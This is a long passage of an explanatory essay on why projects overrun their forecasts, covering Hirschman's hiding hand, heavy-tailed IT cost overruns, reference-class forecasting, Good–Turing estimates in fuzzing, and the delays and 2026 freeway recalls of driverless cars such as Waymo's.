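### Hirschman's hiding hand

The surprises discussed so far all make projects take longer. People also find shortcuts as they work, and if these were as common as obstacles and saved as much time as obstacles add, hidden subproblems would not make projects late on average.

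In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), based on 11 projects, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. He thought this helps, because planners who saw only the difficulties would never start. Since what he called a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, they commit themselves, get stuck, and then find solutions they would not have counted on.

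One of Hirschman's favourite examples was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan, which was built to make paper from nearby bamboo forests. After the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does only once in several decades. The managers had to find bamboo elsewhere and began looking for faster-growing plants. Finding a new raw material was a hidden subproblem, and according to Hirschman the mill was better off for having had to solve it.

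Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 large infrastructure projects from 104 countries. They reasoned that if he was right, costs should exceed their estimates, but benefits should exceed theirs by even more. They measured costs by construction cost and benefits by use in the first year, such as the number of rail passengers.

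On average, costs were 39 percent above the estimates and benefits were 10 percent below. Only 327 projects had figures for both, and 22 percent of those fitted Hirschman's pattern. Denmark's Great Belt bridge was one of them, with costs 45 percent above the estimate and benefits 90 percent above. Cost overruns neither rose nor fell over time, although Hirschman had expected planners to get better at judging risks with experience.

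The test is rough. Suppose a dam is expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 300, but actually costs 150 and brings 390. Costs rose by 50 percent and benefits by only 30 percent, so the test would count the dam against Hirschman, even though its net benefit grew from 200 to 240. First-year traffic is also an odd measure of how creatively people solved problems. But neither objection helps Hirschman's case for the average project, whose costs went up while its benefits went down.

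Lavagnon Ika, a researcher on development projects, objected in 2018 to a version of the test that Flyvbjerg had published alone. The title of his paper called the test a "straw man", meaning that it attacked a claim Hirschman had not made. Ika ran his own test on 161 projects and reported support for the hiding hand. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, he used project supervisors' ratings of success from 1 to 7 and counted 4 and above as successful. They point out that supervisors tend to remember their projects kindly. The cutoff also favours success, since ratings chosen at random would make 57 percent of projects successful.

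These are serious problems, although the description comes from his opponents. Unlike traffic figures, a supervisor's rating can at least reflect a problem that someone solved well. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg writes that Ika accepts one of his main criticisms, that 11 projects were too few to support a general principle. He also quotes a description of the Karnaphuli mill as "a disastrous development failure".

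The 39 percent figure is the most useful one here for understanding hidden subproblems. A project's final cost already includes any savings from shortcuts, so those savings did not offset everything that pushed costs up. In other fields, shortcuts might offset the increases. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that studies of American regulations, though small, have found no systematic bias in forecasts of costs and benefits. Companies facing a new rule sometimes invent a cheaper way to comply than anyone had expected.

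### Two efforts that went faster than expected

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the sequence of human DNA within fifteen years. Its leaders declared the work complete in April 2003, about two years early. Sequencing machines had become much faster and cheaper, which the planners had partly counted on.

The 2003 sequence was called complete, but it left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that researchers could not piece together with the methods of the time. Another group did not fill in most of the missing sequence until 2022. If the original project had been required to include those stretches, it would have finished very late.

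A more recent example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. The technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5 percent when that level launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

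The first score is for the 50 original problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reports that the update dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors were undiscovered rework in a published test. But they cannot account for most of the improvement. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect system would still have scored 58 percent.

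Tier 4 is a weaker example than the genome because a test score is not a project with a schedule. The score rose very quickly, but it doesn't measure how many unlisted problems the developers had to solve. A project can have hidden subproblems and still finish early. If the listed tasks take seven months instead of the planned ten, and unlisted work adds two months, the project finishes a month early.

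### What share belongs to discovery?

To measure the share of a single project's overrun that hidden subproblems explain, a researcher would need the original task list and a record of how people spent their time after work began. None of the overrun studies described here includes such a record. Flyvbjerg's data contain estimated and final costs, while Buehler and colleagues recorded dates.

Even with perfect records, the percentage of an overrun due to hidden subproblems might not make sense. If unlisted tasks add three months to a project but the listed tasks take one month less than planned, the project overruns by two months, and hidden subproblems account for 150 percent of the overrun. Reporting the months of unlisted work directly is clearer.

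RAND's study of pioneer chemical plants comes closest to breaking down overruns by cause. RAND's researchers traced about a quarter of the average shortfall in the estimates to outside causes, such as new regulations, and to deliberate changes of product. The other three quarters includes hidden subproblems, listed items that cost more than planned, and probably some wishful or dishonest estimating. Hidden subproblems therefore explain at most roughly three quarters of the shortfall for those plants. The limit is rough because a new regulation can also create work that nobody had listed.

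There is no comparable upper limit on the share for roads, railways or software, and no lower limit for any of them. The share probably rises with novelty. RAND's formula predicts a much larger overrun for a plant with a new process than for one with a proven process. Some of that difference would come from listed equipment that turned out to be more expensive, but a team using a new process also has more left to find out than a team building its tenth ordinary road. An average across both kinds of project would therefore be a poor estimate for either.

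## How can a forecast allow for problems not yet found?

A forecast can leave room for problems that nobody has identified. DuPont's engineers left such room at Hanford by building about 500 more tubes than the calculations called for. Deciding how much room to leave is harder, and Hofstadter's law seems to imply that no amount will be enough.

### Can any allowance satisfy Hofstadter's law?

Read literally, the law rules out every finite estimate. Suppose a team expects a project to take ten months, remembers the law and raises its estimate to twelve. The law applies to the new estimate too, so the team has to raise it again, and so on without end.

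If the work will take 18 months whatever anyone predicts, a team that predicts 19 will finish early. The law could hold literally only if the finishing date moved later whenever the estimate did. That happens to some extent. Buehler's students, for example, finished the same tutorial later because they had a later deadline. But even then the estimates may approach a limit. If each correction is half the size of the last, an estimate of 10 months rises to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and never passes 20. A team that notices the pattern can correctly predict 20 months.

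The law is more plausible as a claim about people, who base their allowances on the surprises they have already had. Suppose the clinic's manager has installed software at four other clinics, where unlisted work took one, two, three and five months. The manager allows five months, the worst so far. If nothing sets the new project apart from the others, each of the five projects is equally likely to have the most unlisted work, so there is a one in five chance that the allowance will be too small. After n past projects the chance is 1/(n + 1), so the manager would need nineteen past projects to bring it down to 5 percent.

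That is far from "always", but it measures only how often the allowance is too small. The size of the shortfall depends on how much the lengths of such projects vary.

### How long does a late project have left?

Suppose a project that should have taken 12 months is unfinished at month 12. Whether the expected time left is shrinking depends on the distribution of completion times, meaning how often such projects take each length of time.

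If the project is equally likely to finish at any point between month 12 and month 36, the average time left is 12 months at month 12 and shrinks as time passes. With an exponential distribution, an unfinished project has the same chance of finishing each month, however long it has run. If that chance is about 8 percent, the average time left is 12 months at month 12 and still 12 months a year later. This matches Hartree's law, in which the time left stays constant.

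The wait can even grow. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a project lasts longer than t months is

P(T > t) = (m / t)ᵃ

where m is the shortest possible time and a, the tail exponent, controls how rare very long projects are. If a project is still running at month t₀, the chance that it lasts beyond t is (t₀/t)ᵃ, which is the same formula with t₀ in place of m. Its average finishing time is then at₀/(a − 1), as the blog post *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* explains, so

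expected remaining time = t₀ / (a − 1)

If a is 2, a project that is 12 months old has, on average, 12 months to go, and if it is still unfinished at 24 months, it has another 24 to go. If a is 1 or less, the average time remaining is infinite.

| Months elapsed | Months left: equal chances up to month 36 | Months left: exponential | Months left: Pareto, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
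| 18 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 30 | 3 | 12 | 30 |

A few very long projects raise the Pareto averages. Of the projects still running at month 12, half finish by month 17 and only one in nine is still running at month 36. At month 12, a manager could truthfully tell the board that the project will probably finish within six months and that the average wait is another twelve months.

The expected time remaining can grow even though nobody is adding work, because the time already spent is evidence about what kind of project it is. Suppose half of all projects are easy and take 6 months on average, half are hard and take 24, and each kind has a constant chance of finishing in any given month. A new project takes 15 months on average. After a year, most of the easy projects have finished, so a project that is still running has an 82 percent chance of being hard and will take about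 21 more months on average.

The Pareto formula uses only the elapsed time, so the post advises using any further knowledge you have, such as which pieces are complete. For example, a builder with one door left to hang does not need another year, however long the job has already taken. A reader's comment under the post adds that a team can limit the delay by dropping a feature that takes too long.

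### Do overruns have heavy tails?

A formula like this is useful only if real projects have heavy-tailed overruns. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects from companies and US government agencies. The median project matched its estimate, and underruns were about as common as overruns, which does not fit Hofstadter's "always". But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a minority had very large overruns. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

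Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns followed a Pareto tail with exponent a = 1.3. (The paper gives 2.3 because it defines the exponent as a + 1.) For schedule overruns, based on 962 projects, a was 2.3. A project planned for 12 months would then have about 18 months left on average if it was still running at month 24, and about 28 if still running at month 36.

The tail for costs is heavier. A project that has already spent twice its budget would finish at almost nine times the budget on average, though half of such projects would finish below 3.4 times. When the researchers fitted only the more extreme overruns, with a cutoff somewhere between 7 and 19 times the estimate, a fell below 1. They conclude that the average cost overrun for IT projects "does not exist". This seems too strong, since their main fit has a finite average and clients run out of money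 or patience. Still, an average taken from a few dozen past projects can jump when one more disaster is added.

Only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to share data, and firms that keep good records may also run better projects. The data also leave out cancelled projects. The researchers found that a Pareto tail fitted the data better than a lognormal distribution, which has fewer extreme values. Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, had found a lognormal pattern in the schedules of one software company, Landmark Graphics. The choice of distribution matters most for the largest overruns, where both studies have the fewest cases.

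Little also tested the common belief that estimates become more reliable as a project goes on, and found that the range of uncertainty at Landmark stayed nearly the same throughout. Late discoveries would explain this, but so would tasks already on the list that took longer than expected. According to Shape of Code's *multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), Landmark's published records cover 882 estimates for 121 completed projects and are the only public data of their kind for software.

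Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each to explain the heavy tail. About half the components had no links to others, one affected 75 others, and another affected 25. In each project, one random component cost up to 280 times what it should have, and the same overrun spread to every component that depended on it. The simulated overruns also had a heavy tail. Links between parts can produce disasters, as they did in Huberman and Wilkinson's model. But this simulation began with a potentially enormous overrun, so it is less surprising that some projects ended with one.

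Planners can also run over by adding up sensible estimates. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019) argues that a few tasks with very skewed lengths dominate the total. Suppose a planner allows one month for each of ten tasks, and each is as likely to take more than a month as less, but some take far longer. With a fairly wide lognormal spread (a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale), the average task takes 1.65 months, so the ten take 16.5 months on average instead of ten, even without hidden subproblems. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2024) found that activity lengths in construction schedules are also uneven and follow a power law.

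### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting means estimating a project from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects instead of from its own task list. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast* (2020) describes the method. The forecaster chooses a class of similar projects, works out how their results were distributed, and then compares the new project with that distribution.

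Suppose the clinic's manager finds ten past software installations and divides the time each one took by its original estimate. The results are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5. The tasks on the manager's list for the new installation add up to ten months. Eight of the ten past projects took no more than 1.6 times their estimate, so a manager who wants about an 80 percent chance of finishing on time should promise sixteen months. The manager does not need to know what went wrong in the past installations, because the ratios already include the effects of any hidden subproblems, along with those of slow tasks and overly optimistic estimates.

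The British government has used the method for transport projects since 2004. The Department for Transport sorted schemes into groups with statistically similar risks of overrun, and planners increase their estimate by a percentage that depends on the scheme's group. Analysts calculate these percentages separately for different stages of approval, according to a *peer review of optimism bias research report* for the department. This avoids comparing a rough early estimate with estimates made much later in other projects. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005 but recommended using it alongside traditional forecasts.

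Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared British projects, which used reference-class forecasting, with American projects, which did not. The British projects beat their target probability of finishing within budget by 12 percent, while the American projects fell short of theirs by 17 percent. This is encouraging, although the two countries differ in many other ways. A project can also stay within budget because the budget is bigger. If forecasters give projects a 50 percent chance of staying within budget and 60 percent do, the cost forecasts were somewhat too high, and money that could have been spent elsewhere was held in reserve.

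As with Buehler's students, the method corrects the average more easily than it improves individual forecasts, but a reference class still gives the forecaster a range of outcomes, including the bad ones. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* accepts that conventional methods can estimate the median or most likely outcome accurately. If so, past records improve on those methods most for the expensive minority of projects.

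### What if there is no similar project?

The method is less reliable when nobody has done a similar project. Suppose a company estimates that the first commercial fusion power station will cost €10 billion. If its forecasters class the station as a nuclear plant, the average overrun of 134 percent that Flyvbjerg reports for such plants raises the figure to €23.4 billion. If they think it is more like a large bridge or tunnel, the average overrun of 34 percent gives €13.4 billion. The two forecasts differ by €10 billion, and the forecasters have no past fusion stations to check them against.

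A narrow class has the opposite problem, because it may be too small to include a disaster. If one project in a hundred costs ten times its estimate, a class of 30 projects has a 74 percent chance of containing none. Forecasters can adjust for whatever makes the new project unusual, but each adjustment relies on the judgement that the method was supposed to replace.

One remedy is to group projects by how new they are instead of by what they produce. RAND's formula for pioneer chemical plants does this, so a planner could use it to get a rough warning about a process that no other plant had used. It would have been less help to DuPont in 1943, since a plutonium factory was unlike any plant in the sample.

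Forecasters can also use a rule of thumb. *completion estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests doubling the official time remaining. Its author checked the rule against the delays of NASA's SLS rocket. The doubled estimate was a year too pessimistic at one point in 2014 and more than two years too optimistic in 2017, but it stayed within six months of the truth for the last two and a half years. The author admits that a multiplier chosen to fit one rocket may not suit another.

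### Estimating how often something new will happen

Where people can observe the same thing many times, statistics gives a better answer. Suppose the clinic's new software has been in use for a year, and the staff have logged 1,000 incidents. They sort them into types and find that 20 of the types have occurred only once. The probability that the next incident will be of a type they have never seen is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

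missing mass ≈ types seen exactly once / total observations

which here is 20/1,000, or 2 percent.

This works because, if an incident is picked at random from the log, the chance that its type appears nowhere else in the log is exactly 2 percent, since that is true only of the 20 incidents. The picked incident stands in for the next one, which will also be either familiar or new compared with the rest.

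The estimate does not show how many types are left or how serious they are. The 2 percent could consist of 20 types that each cause one incident in 1,000, or 2,000 types that each cause one in 100,000. A new type could be a misspelled letter or a lost blood test.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Böhme compares the fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain to be found. In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-reading program for a week, and each "species" was a different path through the program's code.

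| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1 min 36 s | 15 min 9 s |
| Time since the last new path | 17 min 44 s | 31 s |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

New paths had become about nine times rarer on the second day, but someone who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have thought they were appearing faster. The number of paths seen only once gives a steadier estimate because it is based on the whole record instead of the latest event.

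The last row needs a further estimate of the total number of paths, based on how many the fuzzer has reached exactly once and how many exactly twice. This estimate was less reliable. The figures after 24 hours imply about 5,200 paths in total, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. So after a day it had found at most about 94 percent of the paths, not the estimated 98 percent.

The fuzzer AFL never crashed the program. Böhme argues that the next input is no more likely to expose a vulnerability than to follow a new path through the program, so a test that finds nothing is still evidence of safety. After a day, this upper limit was less than one in a million for each input, but AFL ran a million inputs about every twelve minutes.

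### Why the next bug costs more than the last

The estimate for the next observation does not show how much work it would take to find everything else. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) draws on results from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of computer time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. In one set of test programs, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that a single machine found in five hours and forty minutes. But finding each additional vulnerability within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed rose exponentially with the number of new vulnerabilities.

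This follows if some bugs are much rarer than others. When an input has a probability pᵢ of triggering bug i, the expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose one bug occurs once in 1,000 inputs, a second once in 2,000, a third once in 4,000, and so on. Each takes about twice as many inputs to find as the one before. If finding the first costs a team $1,000 in computing, finding the tenth will cost about $512,000.

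Böhme and Falk estimated how hundreds of machines would perform together by dividing the times recorded in ordinary tests, rather than by running the machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery immediately, so real machines would do worse. The rate of discovery also does not always fall smoothly. For a program called libxml2, the amount of code covered suddenly began to rise faster, and the researchers had to extend the test to three months to see the two phases clearly.

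Their law also applies only to someone who keeps using the same fuzzer. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the discovery rate of a simple fuzzer is inversely proportional to time raised to a power between 2 and 4, while for a crowd of people competing for bug bounties the power is about 0.4. When a search has run ten times as long, the fuzzer's rate is 1 percent or less of what it was, while the crowd's is about 40 percent. The people probably do better because they look in different places, and a bug that one person would hardly ever find may be obvious to another.

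A new kind of searcher can therefore make discoveries cheap again, at least for a while. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) examines the cost of using AI to find vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Developers accepted about one in five of the reports, or 22 vulnerabilities. Nobody has published what the search cost, but if it was between $5,000 and $20,000, each accepted vulnerability cost $227 to $909 to find. Having experts check the reports would have added $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. These are averages for one batch, and the next 22 vulnerabilities could cost far more.

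### When the future is not like the past

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. If the clinic connects its software to a second laboratory, its log of 1,000 incidents no longer represents the incidents to come. The estimate would still be 2 percent on the day of the change, even if half of the following week's incidents were of kinds not seen before.

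The xenon problem at Hanford shows how large the error can be. A long record from a low-power reactor would have suggested that new problems were very unlikely, but that was true only at low power.

The person or machine doing the searching can also change the distribution. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations of it, so one lucky input can lead to many discoveries. Ten minutes into Böhme's test, AFL had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The forecast based on the record so far was 71.7 percent after five more minutes, but AFL reached 83.3 percent. Most of Böhme's other forecasts for this program were within one percentage point, and nothing in the earlier record showed that this one would be so far off.

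Attackers pose a different difficulty. Böhme notes that his guarantees cover only inputs that the fuzzer could generate, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If only one input in a billion lets an attacker break into a computer, they can use that input as often as they like.

The formula may not be useful within a single project, because almost every hidden subproblem there is of a type seen only once. The clinic, for example, had to connect its software to the laboratory's only once, and the clash did not recur after the team solved it. The formula would therefore give a missing mass close to 100 percent however much work remained. The method suits incidents in a system already running, or problems recorded across many similar projects. The estimate also depends on how people sort problems into types, since "login failure" could be one type or a dozen.

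### Giving a probability to something nobody has thought of

A planner with no data to estimate from can still set aside some probability for "something we have not thought of", which was the purpose of the fault tree's line for "all other problems". Philosophers use the term "unawareness" for not having thought of a possibility, and people can know they are unaware of something without knowing what it is.

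Such a line is hard to fill in. If the clinic's manager gives a 10 percent chance to a late delivery that would add two months, the expected delay is 0.2 months. But nobody can work out an expected delay for a 15 percent chance of "something else" without guessing how long a delay it would cause. The manager also doesn't know what evidence should raise or lower that 15 percent.

A second difficulty arises when somebody thinks of a missing possibility. Suppose the manager gives a 60 percent chance to finishing on time, 25 percent to the delays on the list and 15 percent to unknown ones. A receptionist then points out that the software might clash with the laboratory's system, and the manager gives that a 5 percent chance. The manager could take the 5 percent from the 15 for unknown delays, leaving 10, and keep the other figures. That makes sense if the number of unknown problems is fixed and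 the receptionist has identified one of them. But the remark shows that the list missed something important, which is a reason to expect more surprises. It may also change the odds of the delays already on the list, because software that clashes with one system may have trouble reading the old records.

Managers face the same choice when they use up a reserve. Suppose a year-long plan includes four spare months, and unexpected problems take up three of them in the first half. A manager who assumes the project has a fixed stock of problems will think the remaining month is enough, while one who expects surprises to continue at the same rate will ask for two more months.

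Expecting the same rate would have worked well for the clinic whose project uncovered five unlisted tasks. After three months, its team had finished two listed tasks and one unlisted one. At one unlisted task for every two listed, the original ten tasks would grow to fifteen, and the project did take fifteen months. But a forecast made that early depends on a single discovery. If the team had finished three listed tasks in those three months, the same method would have predicted ten months, and if it had finished one listed task and two unlisted ones, thirty.

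## Did rare situations delay driverless cars?

Companies that build driverless cars have published many forecasts, some of which are now old enough to compare with what happened. Engineers often blame the delays on the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up too much of driving to ignore. A car may come across a mattress on a freeway, for example, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call such a situation an edge case if the car has to handle it and its ordinary behaviour does not cover it.

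### What the companies forecast

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels or pedals will carry ride-hailing passengers in 2021 | In October 2022 Ford stopped supporting Argo AI, which was developing the system, and Argo closed |
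| October 2016 | Elon Musk of Tesla: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip by then |
| November 2017 | General Motors: robotaxis will be working in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped paying for the service in December 2024 |
| April 2019 | Musk: Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxis carried passengers in June 2025, in part of Austin, with an employee in each car |

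These forecasts are not a fair sample, because people repeat the ones that failed. But they came from companies that were spending heavily on the technology.

How late a forecast was depends on what counts as finished. Automotive Fleet reported in 2018 that Waymo hoped to launch a ride-hailing service in Phoenix by the end of that year. Waymo launched one that December, but with employees behind the wheel. It offered driverless rides to the public in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A car that could drive itself anywhere was still not available in late 2026.

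In July 2021 Musk wrote on Twitter that he "didn't expect it to be so hard", but that the difficulty was obvious in retrospect. He may have meant that his engineers kept finding work nobody had listed, or that a task they had listed turned out to be enormous, as "search faster" did in computer chess.

### A perfect ride and the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, discussed the delay in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled taking an early Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 (he was unsure of the year). He said the drive was essentially perfect, and it made him think the technology was very close. But the ride, like the clinic's sales demonstration, had mostly shown him ordinary situations.

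Karpathy calls what came next a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and so on. He claims that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. If w is the work for one nine, then

total work = w × log₁₀(1 / failure rate)

Suppose a robotaxi must work 99.999 percent of the time, and each of those five nines takes the same amount of work. A car that works 90 percent of the time still has four fifths of the work ahead of it, although its passengers may think it is nearly finished. Under Cargill's ninety-ninety rule, the last 10 percent would take half of the work.

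This is a recollection, not a measurement, and Karpathy could not say whether his team had gone through two nines or three during his five years at Tesla. A percentage also means little without a unit. If trips are ten miles long, a car that fails once in 10,000 trips has four nines per trip but five per mile. Tech Brew quotes Russell Ong, who works for a company that labels driving data, as saying that carmakers had hoped 99.9 percent would be enough but learned that they needed closer to 99.997 percent. That would make failures about 33 times rarer, which is about one and a half more nines. By Karpathy's rule, those would take about half as much work as the first three.

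Karpathy's rule seems more hopeful than Böhme and Falk's finding that each additional bug takes a fuzzer exponentially more computation to find. Both may be right, because Karpathy seems to be counting engineers' effort. Each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so engineers need ten times as many miles to collect the same number of examples. The total cost of a nine can stay the same only if bigger fleets or more simulation make each mile cheaper about as fast as the number of miles grows.

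### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Engineers also need miles to prove that failures have become rare. Suppose a car fails at random, p times per mile on average. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is about e⁻ᵖⁿ. If p were more than 3/n, that chance would be less than e⁻³, or about 5 percent. After n miles without a failure, an engineer can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that

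failure rate < 3 / n

| Miles without a failure | The car fails less than once in |
|---|---|
| 10 (a demonstration ride) | 3.3 miles |
| 50,000 | 17,000 miles |
| 200 million | 67 million miles |
| 275 million | 92 million miles |

If Karpathy's perfect ride was ten miles long, even a car that failed every twenty miles on average would have been quite likely to complete it without a failure. The second row shows a legal minimum: under rules that California approved in April 2026, companies must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before they can deploy a car (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Even 50,000 miles without a failure could not rule out an average of one failure every 17,000 miles, which is a little more than a typical American drives in a year.

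The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to deaths. American driving caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot establish safety before the public starts using the cars.

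The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. If a company updates its software every few weeks, each version drives slightly differently, and a clean record from the old version may not apply to the new one.

### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

Rarity also makes training harder, a problem Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Many driving systems learn by processing recorded situations in batches and adjusting a little after each batch. If one recording in a million shows a particular danger, 999 out of every 1,000 batches of a thousand recordings will not contain it, so nearly all of the training teaches the system nothing about that danger. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, similarly said that less than 1 percent of the data from its cars is helpful, according to Tech Brew.

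Liu and Feng suggest concentrating training on rare events, building systems that generalise better from few examples, and making dangerous events less common. Simulation can do the first. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo describes running its software through tens of billions of simulated miles, in which the other cars react to the Waymo. Its engineers can expose the software to a car cutting across three freeway lanes without waiting for a real driver to do it.

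But Waymo also writes that driving without a human reveals new situations that simulations and human supervisors might hide. For example, a safety driver who brakes early prevents the engineers from seeing what the car would have done. Hanford's engineers had a similar problem with reactors whose power was too low to show the effect of xenon.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Within a year, Waymo reported 24 entries into closed lanes and work zones. This problem is unusually well documented because American carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

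| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and began updating the software on 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo limited where its cars could drive, so that they would meet fewer closures |
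| 9 November | 3 | California's ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes how its cars entered freeway work zones in the spring. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing the ramps to planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

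The June update was meant to improve recognition of work zones, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more help from remote staff. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart only on 29 July, so the return may have been gradual.

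In the autumn, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again. AutoSpies reports that none of the eleven entries counted in Waymo's second freeway filing (26E086) caused a crash or an injury. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the last three came three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to avoid closures.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a work zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it, including for testing, until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The department noted that the incidents came after an earlier restriction and the corrective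 work that followed May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). It covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars stayed off freeways while Waymo worked on a remedy.

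The June update did not solve the problem, and neither did the first attempt to keep the cars away from closures. The update may have made failures rarer, but nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it. Waymo attributes the autumn entries to unusual circumstances, and some of them may have involved arrangements of cones or signs that its engineers had not seen in the spring.

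The dates also show a weakness in the mileage formula, because thousands of cars gather miles quickly but their mistakes are not independent. Five of the entries came on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November, so at least 18 of the 24 fell on four days. If one human driver misreads a line of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Similarly, the same number overflowed in both of Ariane 5's guidance units.

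### School buses, floods and hand signals

Waymo's other recent recalls show that a car can have the right information and still do the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo's software had long included a feature that moved cars out of the way of buses. After the company changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior in August 2025, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car.

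The older feature had not caused this problem in the millions of miles driven before the change. Waymo updated the cars in November 2025, but the Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had failed.

Floods caused another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove into it at reduced speed. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

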